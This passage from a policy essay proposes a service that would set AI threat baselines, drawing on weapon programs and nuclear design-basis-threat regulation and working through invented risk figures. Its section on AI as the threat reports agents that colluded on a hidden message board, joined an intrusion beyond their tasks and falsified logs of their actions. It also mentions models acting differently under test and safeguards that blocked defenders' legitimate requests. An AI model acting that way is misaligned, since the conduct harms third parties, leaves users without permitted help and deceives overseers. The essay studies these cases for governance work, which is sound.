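Both assessments also measured an open model that already existed. If the service waited for an open model to match the closed one before starting its month of work, the safeguard would arrive about four months after the premise had failed. The service therefore has to base its warning on a forecast made when the closed model appears, and that forecast depends heavily on the gap between closed and open models.

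| Gap | Basis | Time left after a three-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Epoch AI's average for overall capability, October 2025 | None |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for overall capability since January 2026 | 1 month |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's estimate for cyber capability, October 2026 | 3 to 4 months |

The last row fits a cyber premise best, and it makes the task much easier. Four months is still a reasonable planning figure, because it is the low end of AISI's range for cyber tasks and an open model could arrive sooner than is typical. The company could also avoid the race by starting the safeguard three months before it releases its model. This is similar to designing a weapon for the threat ten years past IOC, but with a horizon of months.

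Open-weight developers could give the service more time by delaying releases. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August while it tested the model and gave selected security partners early access. The delay was useful to the partners, but it was less than a sixth of the time the safeguard needs. Even a cooperative developer may have little warning to pass on. Z.ai says on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. The gains came entirely from further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2, so an analyst who watched only for new base models would have missed them.

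Releasing an AI model changes the threat, whereas a new bomber doesn't give the enemy a better radar. An open-weight release gives every attacker a new tool on the same day, and a closed release shows competitors what is possible. The service would have to account for these changes and ask developers to announce releases early. A US executive order of June 2026 already includes a voluntary version of this. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may ask the government whether a model meets a classified cyber threshold and may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The example leaves about the same amount of time.

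### More total risk, less added risk

A hypothetical example shows how much the open model's arrival can widen the gap between total risk and added risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt serious cyber attacks. Their success rate is 1 percent without strong AI help and 5 percent with it. The company's blocks keep 90 percent of these attackers from getting help from its model, so 100 get that help.

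The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.05 + 900 × 0.01 = 14 with the deployment and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 without it, so the deployment adds four.

Now an equally capable open-weight model appears, and 600 of the 1,000 have the skill and equipment to run it. The other 400 still try the company's model, and 40 of them get help from it. That makes 640 people with help and 360 without, or 640 × 0.05 + 360 × 0.01 = 35.6 attacks, compared with 34 without the deployment.

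| Invented example | Attacks with the deployment | Attacks without it | Attacks it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open model | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| After the open model | 35.6 | 34 | 1.6 |
| After, with the new safeguard | 19.6 | 19 | 0.6 |
| After, if the company stops blocking | 50 | 34 | 16 |

Total risk has risen by a factor of about 2.5, while the risk that this deployment adds has fallen by more than half. A company that judges itself only on added risk would conclude that its position had improved, while a government that watches only total risk might blame the company for a rise it didn't cause. The service would have to report both figures, and companies would have to state which one each safety case relies on.

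The third row shows the effect of repairing software if the repairs halve the success rate of attackers with AI help. They prevent 16 attacks a year, though the total stays above the original 14. The last row shows what would happen if the company removed its blocks because it thought the open model had made them pointless. The 400 people who cannot run the open model would all get help from the company's model, and the deployment would add 16 attacks, four times as many as at the start. The deployment added little risk after the open release only because the blocks were still working.

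### A duty to reopen the safety case

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, provides a definition for this part of the service. It would count as an incident any situation that invalidates an AI system's safety case by weakening one of its claims. A rival's open-weight release could therefore be an incident even for a deployment that had behaved perfectly. The proposal is modeled on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms and has no link to weapons, but it uses the same principle as a CIP breach.

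Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Almost every new piece of evidence weakens some claim slightly, and a company that reopened its safety case each time would never finish revising it. The numeric limits would narrow the duty to reopen it to changes the developer had agreed in advance were serious.

The duty could also set a deadline, which the Pentagon's rule on CIP breaches doesn't. A company can restrict a hosted model within hours, much faster than an air force can rebuild its bombers. For example, the duty could require a named executive to sign a decision within ten working days to fix the problem, restrict the deployment, withdraw it, or accept the risk with the expected harm written down. A fall in added risk would justify weaker safeguards only if the company had recalculated the table's last row.

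None of this works for the developer of an open-weight model, who can't restrict the model after releasing it. The safety case would have to hold for as long as people use the copies, so it needs a forecast covering years, much like the forecast for a weapon. That forecast would be less accurate than the one for a hosted model, and the developer would have no way to correct it. Some open-weight releases may therefore be unable to have a convincing safety case for certain capabilities.

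### Test material

Weapon testers rarely have the enemy's newest missile, so they have to validate a stand-in. AI testers would often avoid much of that work, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test against the real threat.

The service would have to imitate what attackers do to open models. CAISI points out that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, so the service should test these models without safeguards. AISI thinks its own results slightly understate what open models can do, because it didn't tune the models for its tests. A useful library would hold modified copies of each model along with the original, and would keep the modified copies under strict control because they would be more dangerous than what the developer published.

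Unlike missiles, AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, a growing problem according to Rosen and Covino. The service could compare behavior in tests with evidence from real incidents, but only after something had gone wrong. For scattered misusers, the tests would also need volunteers with different levels of skill, working with harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. Each round would take weeks, and the four-month example leaves no time for that. Such trials could set the assumptions in a module, and quick automated tests could update them.

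### Access to sensitive data

Defense contractors employ people with security clearances, but AI companies employ many people who are not US citizens, and Hersman considers it unrealistic to spread classified information widely among them. She suggests a small group of cleared experts, one-time briefings for others, and versions of each report with the most secret parts removed. She also wants firewalls so that regulators and prosecutors can't use companies' disclosures to punish them.

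Sharing findings also exposes companies to legal risks. US export control law may forbid a developer from passing on findings that could help someone build a weapon, even in a warning. Competition law can treat an exchange of information between rivals as collusion. Hersman argues that a formal body with clear rules would reduce both risks, though Congress might still have to change the export rules.

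The service could sometimes tell a developer whether a premise still holds while keeping the source secret. The June executive order similarly relies on classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). But engineers can't calculate a safety margin from the service's yes or no, and outsiders can't check the answer.

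Much of the material doesn't need this protection. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so keeping its score secret would mostly leave defenders uninformed. The register of premises is more sensitive, because it would show attackers which facts each safety case depends on. The service could publish its modules on open models, classify those on biological weapons and state hackers, and share each entry in the register only with the developer it concerns and the validator.

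### When an AI system is itself the threat

A VOLT report only has to cover external threats, because US bombers don't attack US bases on their own initiative. An AI service would also have to cover threats from the AI systems themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on the July intrusion at Hugging Face, describes such a case. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them. Agents also worked on ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts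 contained small falsified passages. The investigators' data missed a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

For Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were outside attackers. A baseline service would therefore need a module on AI agents that act against their developers' intentions, and each developer's systems would appear in other companies' threat baselines. The falsified records are a further problem, because a safety case that relies on logs relies partly on evidence the system can alter. The logs that support a claim should be stored where the agents can't reach them.

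The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outsiders to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. The logs and investigations would give the module evidence. Who investigates matters because OpenAI's first account described an attempt to steal benchmark solutions, which METR later found was not the main motive.

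### The design basis threat

Civilian nuclear plants offer a simpler model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US plants, defines a design basis threat, the attack that a plant's security must be able to defeat. The public rule describes this threat in general terms, including cyber attacks and well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and possibly help from an insider. The commission keeps the details secret. Plant owners must meet the standard to keep their licenses, and inspectors stage mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

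| | Weapon programs | Nuclear plants | The AI service sketched here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the threat | Intelligence agencies | The regulator | The service, with a separate validator |
| Who must answer it | The program manager | The license holder | The developer, under a contract or law |
| How testers check | Threat representations | Mock attacks | Downloaded models and volunteers |
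| What follows a change | A board meeting | New orders or a new rule | A signed decision by a deadline |

AI developers now decide for themselves which attackers to defend against. Under the nuclear model, an owner can dispute whether its guards are good enough, but it can't choose a weaker attacker to defend against. Mitch and colleagues describe a comparable regime for AI, in which Congress would require high-risk developers to meet security standards that include protection against states. They rate this option highest for security among those they compare, but expect it to burden the industry most.

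The commission's timetable would be far too slow for AI. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered interim measures in February 2002, tightened the design basis threat in April 2003 and completed the revised rule in 2007. Even the interim measures took five months, longer than the whole gap in the example. A legislature could write the duty to meet the current baseline into law and let the service set the baseline, so that the service could change it without a new rule.

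The nuclear standard also exempts owners from defending against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. AI security proposals are moving toward covering such attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. A private company may not be able to provide this without the intelligence and counterattack options that only a government has. An AI baseline would need to define where the company's responsibility ends. Otherwise, developers will either ignore the hardest threats or claim protection they don't have.

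The design basis threat also does not measure added risk. A nuclear plant is dangerous whatever other plants do, so its owner never has to ask how much risk it adds beyond what nearby plants already pose. The design basis threat suits the theft of model weights, which resembles the theft of nuclear material, much better than it suits misuse.

### False alarms, shared errors and capture

A service that warns early will often be wrong. In the example, starting the safeguard on a forecast rather than after the open model's release saves about four months. At 16 attacks a year, that is about 5.3 attacks. If each costs $10 million and an unnecessary safeguard costs $20 million, acting on a warning pays when the probability p that it is correct satisfies

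p × 53 > (1 − p) × 20

or p above about 27 percent. Nearly three out of four warnings could be false and the policy would still pay for itself. The figures are invented, but the asymmetry is probably real when attacks are expensive. The calculation leaves out what happens after the fifth false alarm, when executives stop reading the warnings.

False alarms can also harm defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion because safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests. A warning that made every developer tighten its refusals would block more defenders in the same way. Repairing software does less damage if the warning is wrong, so the service should favor responses of that kind when its confidence is low.

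Shared AI modules would spread mistakes just as shared weapon modules do. Suppose ten developers each rely on a forecast with a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Whether they share one forecast or use ten independent ones, the expected number of developers relying on a wrong forecast is two. But the chance that all ten are wrong together is 20 percent with a shared forecast, compared with about one in ten million (0.2^10) with independent ones. If the shared forecast were wrong, attackers would find every deployment unprepared at the same time.

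Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, contrast a tactical approach, which starts from the threat, with a strategic one, which starts from the losses the owner can't accept and the constraints that would prevent them. As a hedge, the hacking company could take the strategic approach and ask which conditions must hold even if an equal open model existed today. It would then probably build its safeguard at once and need the forecast less. But precautions cost money, and no company can afford to prepare for every attacker. The service could also publish two estimates when its sources disagree, such as AISI's four to seven months and Epoch AI's six to seven for the cyber gap.

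Capture by developers is the hardest of these problems to prevent by design, because developers have the best data, the models to test and the staff the service would want to hire. Developers' interests differ, though. A company that argues its model adds little risk benefits when the service overestimates what open-weight models can do, while a company that argues total risk is low benefits when the service underestimates it. Companies that sell closed models could also use an alarming baseline to campaign against open competitors.

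Nuclear regulation had a similar problem. In 2006 GAO criticized how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had consulted the industry on its draft design basis threat. GAO said the process created the appearance that the commission changed the draft based on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than on what terrorists might do.

METR's work on the Hugging Face intrusion shows a milder pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. The investigators wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and were unusually candid. A permanent service would face the same worry every month.

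Hersman would give companies a share in governing her center so that information flows both ways. That would help with cooperation but is a poor arrangement for a body that validates. Companies could instead supply facts and comment on drafts without a vote on the result, and the service could publish their objections. The service should also publish its old forecasts alongside what happened. If the forecasts kept erring in the developers' favor, outsiders could see that without access to classified files.
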